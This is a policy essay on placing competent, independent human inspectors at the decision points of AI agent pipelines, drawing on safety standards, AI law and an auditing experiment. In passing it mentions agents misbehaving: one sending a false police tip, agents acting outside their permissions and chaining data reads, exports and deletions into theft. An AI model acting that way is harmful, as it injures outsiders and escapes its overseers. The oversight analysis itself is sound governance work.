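IEC 61508 is the main international standard for electronic systems that keep people safe, such as one that closes a valve when tank pressure gets too high. It grades each safety function by a safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4, with higher levels where more depends on the system working.

The standard distinguishes four kinds of check, which are explained in *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), guidance from the 61508 Association, a British industry group. Verification checks whether one stage of the work, such as a design, meets the objectives for that stage. Validation checks whether the finished system meets its safety requirements. An audit checks whether people follow the procedures, but not whether the system is safe. An assessment is a judgement on whether the system achieves the safety it needs, including whether the requirements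 themselves were complete and sufficient.

The $45,000 consulting invoice in *TRACE* shows why this last point matters. A verifier who had only the agent's outdated procedure would have approved the invoice. An assessor would have asked where the procedure's threshold for procurement review came from, and could have found that company policy had since lowered it.

An assessor must evaluate the whole safety system before the hazard exists, for example before a chemical plant starts up. The airline inspector is therefore a closer match for the inspector at a decision point. An assessor would judge whether a payment pipeline is fit to run, rather than judging an individual payment as an inspector would.

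A higher SIL requires a more independent assessor. Yokogawa, which sells such assessments, summarises the 2010 edition's scale on its page *Functional Safety Assessments*. SIL 1 requires at least an independent person. SIL 2 has the same minimum, but an independent department is preferred. SIL 3 requires at least an independent department, and preferably an independent organisation. SIL 4 requires an independent organisation.

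*Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fries, 2003), written for a US government research institute, adapts the scale to mining equipment. It defines an independent person as someone separate from the activities and direct responsibilities of the phase under assessment, so an engineer who wrote the specification might still count as independent when assessing the code. An independent department is separate from the departments responsible for the work.

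At the top of the IEC scale, a "third party" must have separate management and other resources, but it can be a division or subsidiary of the same company. Omron's *Is there any correlation between the level of independence required*, which quotes the IEC text, confirms that a company may be able to use its own people as an "independent organization" if they have separate management and resources. The same people could never be Type A under ISO/IEC 17020, which excludes any body belonging to the company that makes or uses the item. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise "independent assessment" to the highest IEC level even if the assessors and designers work under the same owner.

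Sammarco and Fries list factors besides severity that may call for a more independent inspector, including greater complexity, a novel design or technology, no standardised design, and little experience or service history. A typical agent pipeline in 2026 has nearly all of these. A company that would choose the "independent person" level for an ordinary payment program has good reason to choose at least a separate department when an agent does the same job.

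According to the 61508 Association, assessors should be competent auditors who understand risk management, quality management and the specific work they assess. They need enough breadth to notice what is missing, because the most serious failures tend to be in areas that nobody has addressed. People who work beyond their experience are often unaware of what they don't know. The person accountable for the assessment should be an expert who can think beyond the standard rules. These requirements are sensible but difficult to test, because a company can check an assessor's certificate much more easily than their ability to notice what is missing.

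Assessors recommend acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection. The verdict is formally advice, because the plant's owner remains responsible for the system and has to resolve the findings. It still has force because the assessment must confirm a list of conditions before anyone introduces the hazard, and because an owner who started up after a rejection would have trouble showing a regulator that it took reasonable care. The 61508 Association suggests that an assessor who meets a defensive reaction may need to be less critical and more understanding. That may well help people to hand over evidence, but it would be bad advice on how to reach a verdict.

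According to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), a third edition was still in development when voting on Part 1 closed on November 13, 2026. It adds more detailed requirements on competence and an annex on levels of independence. IEC's 2025 draft of Part 1 gives verification and validation their own tables of minimum independence, alongside one for audit and assessment, so graded independence requirements would no longer apply only to the assessor.

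An automated check that blocks bad payments is closer to a valve that closes when the pressure rises than to an assessor, and it is the kind of thing an assessor assesses. The standard sets numerical targets for such functions. For a function that rarely has to act, the 2025 draft allows a target no lower than an average of one dangerous failure in 100,000 demands, which its drafters regard as the limit of what relatively complex systems can currently achieve. The counterpart for an inspector is the miss rate, the share of real faults that it passes. The standard's guidance on assessors gives no comparable number for people, which suggests that a company may end up knowing more about the reliability of its automated inspector than about that of its human one.

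### NASA's software reviewers and banks' model validators

NASA has a separate programme, independent verification and validation (IV&V), that checks the software for its missions. NASA's *IV&V Overview* takes its three-part definition of independence from the engineering body IEEE, whose standard on the subject is IEEE 1012.

Technical independence means that the reviewers use their own expertise to assess the work, separately from the developer. Managerial independence means that a separate organisation runs the review and chooses which parts of the software to examine, which techniques to use, when to do it and which problems to pursue. Financial independence means that the budget sits outside the development organisation. NASA funds the programme from a central directorate, but projects may also pay for services directly, which somewhat weakens financial independence.

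Managerial independence is the part that companies with agents are most likely to overlook. Under the IEEE definition, the reviewer chooses what to examine. Suppose instead that an agent's developers choose which payments the inspector sees and summarize each one. The inspector might be a different person in a different department, as the airline rules require, and still see only what the developers thought worth showing.

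What needs review depends on how critical each part of the software is. NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023) directs reviewers to three questions: whether the software will do what it is supposed to do, refrain from what it is not supposed to do, and respond as expected under adverse conditions. A test of an invoice agent usually covers the first question, but the false police tip would have failed the second.

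Under the framework, each project plans for competence by identifying what training its analysts need, which may cover NASA's standards, the analysis tools or the particular mission. Mission training is easy to neglect, but an expert in software testing may know nothing about landing on Mars. More serious findings get an extra review by colleagues before they go to the mission project.

NASA's reviewers evaluate whether a project has met the criteria for moving to the next stage, recommend whether it should proceed, and track each issue until they or the project close it. The project's management makes the decision, and the reviewers cannot veto it. Their influence therefore depends on open issues being visible and awkward to ignore. This arrangement is reasonable for a spacecraft two years from launch, but it would work badly for a payment that goes out within seconds.

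US bank supervisors expect the people who review a model to have influence as well as competence. In their 2011 guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency called for "effective challenge" of the models that banks use, for example, to price loans or estimate losses. They defined this as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. They said it depends on incentives, competence and influence.

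Under that guidance, validation was generally meant for people who had not built or used the model and had no stake in whether it passed. Developers and users could do some of the work if an independent party reviewed it critically. Validators needed the skills to understand the model and explicit authority to challenge its developers and report findings to senior management.

Requiring challenge to be "effective" is stricter than requiring separation, because a skilled and independent validator fails the test if nobody acts on the reports. But influence is harder to verify than reporting lines. A bank can give its validation department the right reporting lines and still habitually ignore its objections, and an outsider might need years of records to notice.

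### The regimes compared

| Regime | What needs inspection | Who may inspect | Competence | Independence | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear quality rules | Work that affects quality, with any hold points listed in advance | Anyone who did not do the work | General duty to train staff | A different person, with freedom from cost and schedule pressure | Section 72.160 has no procedure; work past a hold point needs the representative's consent |
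| US airline maintenance | Work that could endanger the aircraft if done badly | Named people, each for listed inspections | Certificate, training, qualification and authorisation | A different person in a separate line of management | Inspection supervisors, or the person over both functions |
| ISO/IEC 17020:2026 | Whatever the client, scheme or regulator specifies | Authorised staff of an inspection body | Training, mentoring, authorisation and observation at work | Type A or Type non-A | People not involved in the first decision, on appeal |
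| IEC 61508 | The whole safety system, before the hazard exists | An assessor with evidence of competence | Auditing, safety principles and knowledge of the specific work | Person, department or organisation, rising with the SIL | The owner decides and stays responsible |
| NASA's IV&V | Software, according to how critical it is | Analysts in a separate programme | Training planned for each project | Technical, managerial and financial | The project's management decides |
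| US bank model guidance of 2011 | Models that the bank relies on | Objective, informed people | Skill to find a model's limitations | No stake in whether the model passes | Senior management, after hearing the challenge |

The regimes agree most closely that people may not pass their own work. The one explicit exception is for non-A bodies, and it applies only where a scheme allows it. The regimes also tie competence to a particular kind of work, so a general reputation for good judgement doesn't qualify anyone.

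These fields differ on whether the inspector can stop work. Airline inspectors and nuclear representatives can, while assessors, NASA's reviewers and bank validators mostly advise. Usually, those who judge a single piece of work can hold it back, and those who judge a whole system report to whoever runs it. A decision point concerns a single action, so the airline and nuclear rules are the closer models.

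These are all requirements, and the existence of a requirement is not evidence that it works. Several industries ban self-inspection, which is some reason to trust the ban, but they may have copied one another.

### Where agents strain the comparison

The most obvious difference is speed. In *Functional Safety*, teaching material from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Lundteigen (2026) estimates that an IEC 61508 assessment typically takes one or two people a few days to prepare and another day or two on site. An airline inspection is shorter and takes place while the aircraft is already in a hangar. An agent can read an invoice, match it and request payment within a minute, so waiting for even a prompt human inspector will account for nearly all the time the payment takes.

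Delay doesn't matter for many payments, since an invoice due in thirty days can wait until the afternoon. It matters where an agent's value lies in acting at once. In those cases, the nuclear rule's fallback of monitoring the process when nobody can inspect the product works less well, because it relies on a process that repeats. A welding machine with the same settings and the same steel makes much the same weld each time, so the settings are good evidence about the weld. A language model can handle two nearly identical invoices differently, so knowing that it followed its usual process is weaker evidence about any one payment.

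Volume is also a problem. Suppose a large company's agents make 10,000 payments a day and an inspector needs two minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take 333 hours of work a day, or more than forty full-time inspectors. Airlines limit the number of inspections by listing only the dangerous jobs, and a company can do the same. Assessors limit it by spot-checking. ISO/IEC 17020 also allows sampling, with a sampling plan that should use statistical methods where appropriate.

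Sampling is a good way to learn how often an agent errs, but it can't protect the payments outside the sample. If an inspector examines one payment in fifty, a single fraudulent payment has a 98% chance of going out unexamined. A manufacturer can sometimes accept this risk because it can hold a whole batch of bolts until the sample passes. A company could also hold a day's payments, and for routine suppliers it probably should. But holding a batch helps only with faults that are common enough to appear in the sample or that affect the whole batch.

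The most fundamental difficulty is that these regimes assume the inspector has a specification to check against. A weld has a drawing and a repair has a manual, so an inspector who finds a three-millimetre gap where the drawing shows one millimetre doesn't need to argue that it is wrong. Some of an agent's decision points can be checked the same way, such as whether a supplier confirmed a new account number. But no specification settles whether an agent's message to a customer is misleading or whether a mismatch on an invoice is harmless, and two competent people may disagree.

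Lundteigen identifies the same gap in AI itself. Conventional safety software has an explicit specification, but a trained system's specification is only implicit in its training data. Lundteigen gives this as one reason the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 does not permit AI in safety systems. Other reasons are that nobody can review a trained system's code in the usual way and that its behaviour is less predictable. The 2025 draft would permit some classes of AI software, one of them only with additional requirements. If an AI inspector worked without a stated requirement, neither the action nor the inspector would have a specification to check against.

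The older industries did not have complete specifications either. The 61508 Association notes that specification errors caused almost half of serious hazardous incidents in the past, and that assessors commonly find safety requirements incomplete. These industries dealt with the problem by assigning somebody to question the requirements and by giving inspectors a way to respond when an item didn't fit them.

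Inspectors in agent pipelines particularly need a third answer besides "pass" and "fail", which is that no requirement covers the case. With only those two, an inspector at a decision point will be tempted to pass anything the rules don't forbid, as a literal reader of Anthropic's instructions would have passed the police tip. Under ISO/IEC 17020, an inspector whose item does not match its description stops and contacts the client. Similarly, an inspector who finds that no requirement covers an agent's action should hold the action and send the question to whoever is responsible for the requirement. If that person is hard to reach, the queue will grow, and the company will find out fairly quickly which requirements are missing.

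## What AI laws, standards and government guidance require

AI-specific rules are newer and looser than the rules for welds and aircraft. Most call for a person to oversee an AI system, or for an outside body to assess the system or the company behind it. Only one of the main binding rules stops an organisation from acting on an individual result until somebody has checked it, and it covers face recognition and similar systems.

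### The EU AI Act and its new dates

The broadest of these laws is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Its stricter duties apply to two groups of "high-risk" systems. The first group covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III, in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The second group falls under the product-safety laws listed in Annex I and includes, for example, AI that acts as a safety component in a medical device. The Act calls the company that puts a system on the market its "provider" and an organisation that uses the system a "deployer".

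The duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the date to December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2, 2028 for Annex I systems. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

If a provider lawfully sells even one unit of a system before the cut-off, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. The amendment doesn't settle whether replacing an agent's language model counts as a significant change. It probably should, since the model makes the decisions.

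### A person who can step in

Article 14 of the EU AI Act contains its main rule on human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must design a high-risk system so that "natural persons" can effectively oversee it during use. The phrase means human beings, so a second AI model can't be the overseer, though it can help the person who is.

The system has to let these people understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output, override or reverse it, and stop the system safely. It must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust an answer because a machine gave it. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

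This list describes what an overseer must be able to do. For most systems, Article 14 requires that someone can stop the system, but not that the system wait for them before acting. A clerk with a stop button who watches forty applications a minute scroll past could arguably satisfy every item on the list. Being able to reverse an output also doesn't help when the resulting action can't be undone.

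The article can be read more strictly, because oversight has to match the system's risks and level of autonomy. A provider might conclude that an agent taking irreversible actions needs a hold point. Another provider could decide that a dashboard is enough for the same agent, and nothing in the article shows which of them is wrong.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Authority and support matter because a reviewer who can't say no, or has ten seconds per case, is of little use. But the article doesn't specify what knowledge is necessary or how to check that an overseer has it. Nor does it require deployers to keep a list of named inspectors, as airlines do.

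Article 26 doesn't mention independence, so the overseer can be the engineer who set up the agent, or a manager whose bonus depends on how many cases the agent closes. The deployer can also organise its own staff as it likes.

A weaker duty covers people who work with any AI system, high-risk or not. Article 4 used to require companies to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". The European Union now requires them only to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, and they need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. Lawmakers made the change to reduce the burden on small companies. That is reasonable for a bakery that uses a chatbot to write menus, but the same relaxed duty covers a clerk who approves an agent's payments before they are made.

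### Two people for a face match

Article 14(5) is the exception, and is much more like an airline rule. It covers remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, usually by their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

Suppose a football club uses cameras to spot banned fans, and the system matches a man at the gate to a name on its list. The stewards can't turn him away because of the match until two people have each confirmed it. This check meets all four conditions for an inspection. The requirement being checked is that the two faces belong to the same person, and the two people who confirm the match are together an inspector. Article 12 of the Act requires the system's logs to identify them.

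The word "separately" is the article's only requirement of independence. It presumably rules out having the second person countersign the first one's answer, although the article doesn't say whether the second may see that answer before checking. Neither person has to be independent of the club, so two stewards on the same shift, with the same supervisor and the same impatient queue, would meet the requirement.

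Lawmakers also exempted law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person check where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these settings can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exemption removes the check where an error may do the most harm. A police force could answer that it sometimes has only seconds to act and one officer to spare. That is a good argument for skipping the check in urgent cases, but a weak one when officers have days to follow up a match.

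### Outside assessors

The Act sets its strictest independence rules for "notified bodies", organisations that national authorities approve to assess high-risk systems before sale. According to the European Commission's *Article 31* page, a notified body must be independent of the system's provider, the provider's competitors, and anyone else in the supply chain with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors can't be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk systems, though the body may use an assessed system that its own operations need. They also can't sell consultancy that might conflict with their judgement.

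The competence requirements for notified bodies are also more specific than those for overseers. A notified body must have permanent access to staff with experience of the relevant types of AI system and data. The 2026 amendment adds a list of codes for product areas, biometric systems and underlying technologies, and a body may assess only what its approval covers.

However, few providers of Annex III systems will ever deal with a notified body. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a provider of a biometric system can choose between a notified body and its own internal control if it has fully applied the EU's official "harmonised" standards. If those standards don't exist or the provider hasn't fully applied them, it must use a notified body. Providers of all other Annex III systems, including those for hiring and education, assess themselves. The Commission can later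 require notified bodies for these uses too, but it must consider whether self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

For products under Annex I, the provider follows the procedure in the product's own safety law. The 2026 amendment clarifies that a manufacturer doesn't need an outside assessment merely because the product contains a high-risk AI component.

Even when a notified body takes part, the provider normally picks and pays it. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026), an article on auditing AI agents, gives notified bodies its highest grade for independence of control. That seems too generous, because the article's own scale reserves this grade for auditors appointed and paid by someone other than the audited company.

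The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025. Developers who sign its safety chapter commit to having independent external evaluators test models that may pose systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. To qualify, evaluators must know the risk in question, have skill and experience in testing models, and be able to keep information secure. This describes competence better than Article 26 does, because it ties expertise to a particular risk. But a developer can go without external evaluators if its model is similar to or safer than one already assessed, or if the developer has searched and found nobody suitable. The second exception suggests that the drafters expected a shortage of qualified evaluators. According to the European Union, such codes have "limited legal effect", and following one doesn't create a legal presumption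 of compliance.

All of these assessors examine a system or a model. None of them would see an individual payment or job application.

### Certifiers, city auditors and professional certificates

Companies can ask an outside firm to certify that they manage AI in line with the standard ISO/IEC 42001. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006:2025, requires these certifiers to be impartial and adds knowledge of AI to the usual competence rules. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that this second standard doesn't address whether a certifier's AI tools run on the same model as the client's, or whether someone could have altered the client's records.

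The certificate covers the management system. A certified company might have a well-documented process for handling payment risks and still let an agent send $9,000 to a thief, and the certifier would not necessarily have done anything wrong. In 2025, the committee behind these standards was also drafting ISO/IEC 42105, which gives guidance on human oversight. Because it is only guidance, it won't by itself oblige a company to put anyone at a decision point.

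Since 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The city's rules define an independent auditor as a person or group capable of objective and impartial judgment on everything the audit covers. They exclude anyone who has been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool, and anyone who has a job at the employer or the vendor or a significant financial interest in either.

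That definition requires no training, exam or experience. Someone who has never calculated a selection rate could qualify, as long as they had no stake in the result. Article 26 has the opposite weakness, since it requires competence but sets no limit on self-interest. A law that required both competence and independence would be better than either.

Neither law requires the person checking to hold a professional certificate. ISACA, an association of IT auditors, did launch an AI audit credential in 2025 for people who already hold a recognised audit qualification. In its September 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance, the UK government treats professional certification or registration as the most promising way to raise quality, but it starts with a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills that people in the field need.

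This order makes sense because an exam needs an agreed body of knowledge to test. It also means a company hiring an "AI auditor" in 2026 learns fairly little from the title. A certificate can show that someone knows how to plan an audit, but it is weaker evidence that they would notice a supplier's bank account changing two days before a large payment.

### What governments advise

The Australian Government's AI technical standard for its agencies has an addendum on agents. Statement AGT.8 of the addendum requires agencies to monitor each agent and the whole system continuously. It suggests a long and useful list of things to watch for, including drift away from goals, conflicts between agents, poisoned memory and actions outside an agent's permissions. It also recommends a "control tower", a central layer with real-time dashboards and audit trails. The statement doesn't specify who has to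 respond when the dashboard shows a problem, or what that person needs to know.

It also suggests dividing up monitoring duties to prevent overlap. This saves effort when two teams are reading the same error logs, but it could do harm at a decision point, where a second check on a payment is meant to overlap with the first.

Singapore's voluntary framework comes closest to placing an inspector at an agent's decision points, because it calls for human approval at significant checkpoints. It also advises companies to train the people who approve to recognise common ways agents fail, and to check regularly whether the oversight still works. The advice on regular checks is rare in these documents and worth copying.

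The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (September 2026) helps public bodies list their AI risks and choose how to treat them. If a project relies on a human in the loop, the toolkit has the team ask whether that user has "the requisite expertise and information". The need for information is easy to overlook, and a reviewer of the false police tip would have lacked it with only a summary to read. The toolkit also suggests proficiency standards for users, and tests by people "independent from the AI project team" to counter groupthink.

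Ghanem and Al-Bander object that a team could mark the independent testing as done, and lower its recorded risk, even if the testers used the same family of models as the system under test. They are right about the wording, which treats independence as something testers either have or lack.

The toolkit also makes a riskier suggestion, which is to tell end users that they use the system's outputs at their own risk and are responsible for verifying them. It classifies this as "transference" of risk. A department that did only this would make every user an inspector without giving them the time, evidence or authority to inspect.

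| Instrument | Who checks | Competence | Independence | Must a single action wait? | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | People whom the deployer assigns | "Necessary" competence and training | None | No | Law, not yet applicable |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | At least two people | "Necessary" competence and training | Each verifies separately | Yes | Law, not yet applicable, with exemptions |
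| EU AI Act, Article 31 | A notified body | Experience with the relevant type of AI | From the provider, its competitors and others with a stake | No | Law, where Article 43 calls for an outside body |
| EU code of practice | External evaluators | Knowledge of the risk and skill in testing | Independent of the developer | No | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | A certification body | Auditing and AI | Impartiality | No | Voluntary |
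| Local Law 144 | An independent auditor | None | No role in the tool or stake in the employer or vendor | No, but the tool needs an audit before use | City law |
| Australian Government, Statement AGT.8 | The agency | None | None | No | Required of government agencies |
| Singapore's framework | A human approver | Training in how agents fail | Suggests separate monitoring agents | Yes, at significant checkpoints | Voluntary |
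| *AI Risk Management Toolkit* | Users and separate testers | "Requisite expertise" | Testers from outside the project team | No | Guidance |

### Does the purchasing pipeline legally need an inspector?

The AI Act doesn't require an inspector at any of the pipeline's four decision points, as long as the pipeline only pays companies for goods and services. Annex III doesn't list paying suppliers, so accepting new bank details, clearing a mismatched invoice, releasing a payment and writing to the ledger will stay outside Articles 14 and 26, even after December 2027. Of the Act's rules on staff competence, only the softened duty to support AI literacy applies.

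The classification can change when suppliers are individuals. Annex III covers systems that assess a person's creditworthiness, so a pipeline that scored a self-employed carpenter's finances before paying a deposit could be high-risk. Its exception for detecting financial fraud would probably cover a check on whether the carpenter's bank details are genuine. The employment entry could apply if an agent assigned work to freelancers based on its assessment of their performance. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, notes that an Annex III system that profiles individuals is always high-risk and can't use the Act's exemption for minor tasks.

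Splitting the work among several agents is unlikely to help a company avoid a high-risk classification. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* in May 2026. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft covers linked agents that coordinate their actions for a high-risk purpose. An agent that collects a freelancer's ratings, another that ranks them and a third that sends the job offers would then be classified together.

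Even for a high-risk pipeline, Article 14 would require the company only to appoint a competent overseer who could step in. The deposit could still go out before that person had looked at it.

Ordinary financial law can require more control without naming an inspector. For example, companies listed in the United States must keep accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's "general or specific" authorisation. Management could meet this requirement with a standing policy that lets the agent pay any matched invoice below a limit. Auditors, banks and insurers may insist on a second signature, but that is a matter of contract or practice.

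Guidance gives a company more reason to act. Under Singapore's framework, releasing a large payment would surely be a significant checkpoint, and changing bank details should be one too. The UK's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* is less useful for finding the right step. It scores each risk by multiplying likelihood by impact, both rated from 1 to 5, and its sample scale rates a loss of £10,000 to £50,000 as "minor". A department that put the chance of a £40,000 fraud below 5% would score it 2 out of 25. This is a reasonable way to rank risks, but a department using it could easily overlook the bank-details step, where one small edit redirects every later payment.

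### Too vague to test, or too early to prescribe

One complaint about these rules is that nobody can fail them. If two overseers of a hiring system attended the same half-day course and both may overrule the system, Article 26 gives a regulator no obvious way to tell them apart, even if one spots nine out of ten wrongly rejected applicants and the other spots one out of ten. The IAPP, an association for privacy and AI governance professionals, reports that teams asked about human oversight point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. Such a chart shows who reports to whom but very little about who can recognise a bad decision.

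The measurements needed to settle such a case rarely exist, even in professions with long experience of checking. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a review by the UK's audit regulator that found the six largest audit firms did not formally monitor how their automated tools affected audit quality.

*Article 14 at runtime* (2026), a post on a European Commission forum, argues that oversight of agents is applied to the wrong unit. An agent may have permission to read, export and delete data. Each call can look harmless in a test before release, but making all three in a row is a typical way to steal data. The post concludes that effective oversight requires every consequential action to be allowed, sent to a person or refused, with the decision recorded. It adds that any risk score should come with its uncertainty, because a score of 0.4 with a range of 0.15 to 0.85 calls for more caution than one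 with a range of 0.35 to 0.45.

This is sound engineering advice, but it overstates the law, because Article 14 requires effective oversight and doesn't mention a decision per action except for biometric matches. The post also describes deployers justifying their logs to a notified body, which most providers of Annex III systems, let alone deployers, will never have to do. It includes a question to other readers about whether notified bodies want evidence for each action, each session or each day, which suggests that the rule is vague even to people who work on compliance.

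Remy Wehrung, replying to the post, argues that a precise rule would be worse and warns of "a form of computational pre-clearance" in which every tool call needs permission. Wehrung points out that nobody regulates banks by reviewing each employee's keystrokes, and would rather ask why the agent had permission to read, export and delete. Henri Sirkkavaara, who defends the post and offers an open-source tool for such checks, replies that banks do score every transaction and send only a small share to people. The banking analogy supports Sirkkavaara more than Wehrung. But Wehrung is right to ask about permissions, since an agent that can't delete anything needs no inspector for deletions.

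Lack of experience is a stronger reason to wait than the fear of too many prompts. Few companies have run long agent pipelines for any length of time, and nobody knows which checks work best. A law written today might well require a named employee to click "approve" on every payment above some amount. Employees would be clicking by reflex within a month, and a better automated check might struggle for approval because the law already required an employee to do the job. EU lawmakers seem to share some of this concern. In the 2026 amendment, they dropped the Commission's power to impose a single template for monitoring high-risk systems after sale, partly so that providers could fit the plan to their own organisation.

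Waiting has a drawback too, since companies are building pipelines now and will find hold points harder to add later. Most of the objection to precise rules is to prescribing methods. A regulator could leave the method open and still require a company to list its decision points, name who or what may release each one, and report how many deliberately planted faults each inspector caught and how many sound actions it blocked. Airlines already have to keep such a list and the names, under a rule that doesn't permanently fix how an inspector examines a bolt.

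Planted faults won't resemble every real fraud, and a small company would find the tests expensive, so such a duty should probably start with large or irreversible actions. The numbers would be rough, but they would give a regulator something to question, which the "necessary competence" requirement does not.

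## Independence from those who build, run and pay

Whether an inspector will hold a real payment when the finance director wants it sent today depends partly on who controls the inspector's job. A test with planted faults can show how many errors the inspector catches, but not whether the inspector will resist that pressure.

An inspector has principal independence if the people who build, run or profit from the work neither control nor pay the inspector. A principal is the person on whose behalf someone else acts. Principal independence describes the inspector's position, while impartiality and objectivity describe the inspector's conduct. An impartial inspector treats every supplier and colleague alike, and an objective inspector judges by the evidence and the stated requirement.

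An inspector can have principal independence, impartiality or good evidence without having the other two. A purchasing clerk who holds back an invoice from the boss's favourite supplier is impartial but still works for the boss. An outsider who distrusts all foreign suppliers is independent but biased. Someone who passes any invoice with a smart letterhead favours nobody but relies on poor evidence. Principal independence is the easiest of the three to check, because a contract shows who can dismiss the inspector, while a bias may only show up over hundreds of verdicts.

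### How control can bend a verdict

Suppose the purchasing pipeline's inspector is about to hold a $200,000 payment on the last day of the quarter. The supplier will complain and a discount will lapse right away, but the benefit of holding the payment is uncertain. The payment is probably sound, and even a fraud might go unnoticed for weeks. A manager responsible for paying suppliers on time therefore has a reason to prefer a lenient inspector.

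That preference matters only if the manager can act on it. A manager who appoints the inspector can choose someone lenient and never need to apply pressure. One who sets the inspector's pay can reward speed, for example with a bonus for payments released on time. The power to dismiss the inspector or end their contract is a more direct threat. A manager who is the only reader of the inspector's reports can overrule a refusal without the board hearing of it.

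The argument also assumes that inspectors respond to these powers, but not that they are corrupt. An honest inspector who remembers the dispute over the last refusal may approve the next doubtful invoice.

A company may not want a lenient inspector at all. When it pays a fraudster, it loses its own money, so its owners should want a strict inspector even if the manager with a payment target doesn't. Moving the inspector out of that manager's control may then be enough. The owners have less reason to care when the loss falls on someone else, such as the police department that received Claude's false tip, so the case for an inspector from outside the company is strongest where the agent's mistakes mainly hurt outsiders.

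### Four places to put the inspector

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade principal independence from 0 to 3. Their scale is for audits, but it fits the purchasing pipeline's inspector well.

| Who inspects | Grade | What they know best | What they can lose | How the company can capture them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team that runs the pipeline | 0 | How the agents work and which suppliers send odd invoices | Their targets and their pride in the system | It doesn't need to, since they judge their own work |
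| Another team under the same management | 1 | Company policy and whom to phone | Promotion, budget and goodwill | Through the boss they share with the pipeline's team |
| An outside firm that the company pays | 2 | Frauds at other clients | The contract | By threatening to hire a more lenient firm |
| A body that another party appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access | 3 | Losses across many companies | The appointment | By controlling the explanations that the body relies on |

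The grades measure how independent an inspector is of the company, not how good the inspector is. The pipeline's own team would probably notice sooner than anyone else that an agent had misread a new invoice format, but it would probably also take the longest to conclude that its own design was at fault.

The scale also leaves out a useful position between grades 1 and 2. A payments-control team that reports to the board's audit committee is still in-house, but nobody above it has a target for prompt payment. It may be more independent than a small outside firm that earns half its income from the same company. Type A status doesn't rule out such dependence, since a Type A body can bill the client whose items it inspects.

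At grade 3 the inspector still has an incentive to please whoever appoints it. If a bank appoints the inspector and has to refund frauds, but loses nothing when a legitimate payment is late, the inspector will tend to block too many payments. This is better than letting frauds through, but the company's suppliers will be paid late.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should appoint and pay inspectors comes from an experiment on factory pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes two years of work with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India.

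Under the existing system, plants with high pollution potential hired private auditors to measure their emissions in three seasons of the year and report to the regulator. The system already had safeguards that reformers often ask for. Audit teams needed technical degrees, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

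The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, and the researchers randomly chose about half of them for new auditing terms. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned more.

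The colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old terms and found 59% of them above the legal limit for airborne particles, while auditors had reported 7%. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings under the old terms falsely showed compliance. The new terms cut such false reports by about 80%.

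Some firms worked under both sets of terms at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants under the new terms than at plants under the old ones. Because this compares the same firms under both sets of terms, the difference can't be put down to more honest firms joining the scheme. The firms evidently knew how to measure pollution and did it when the terms rewarded them for it.

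The plants also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme polluters, which would explain this pattern. The size of the drop is less certain than the change in reporting because it depends partly on a few plants with very high readings. Capping those readings reduces the estimated drop to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

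Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed, or that having a neutral party pay auditors is enough. The auditors also earned more, and someone checked their work. Plants could still have shopped for a lenient auditor if the only change had been a fixed fee, and random assignment alone would not have covered the cost of taking the samples. Weaker evidence suggests that two of the changes mattered separately. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, and auditors who had recently had a reading repeated became more accurate even at plants under the old terms.

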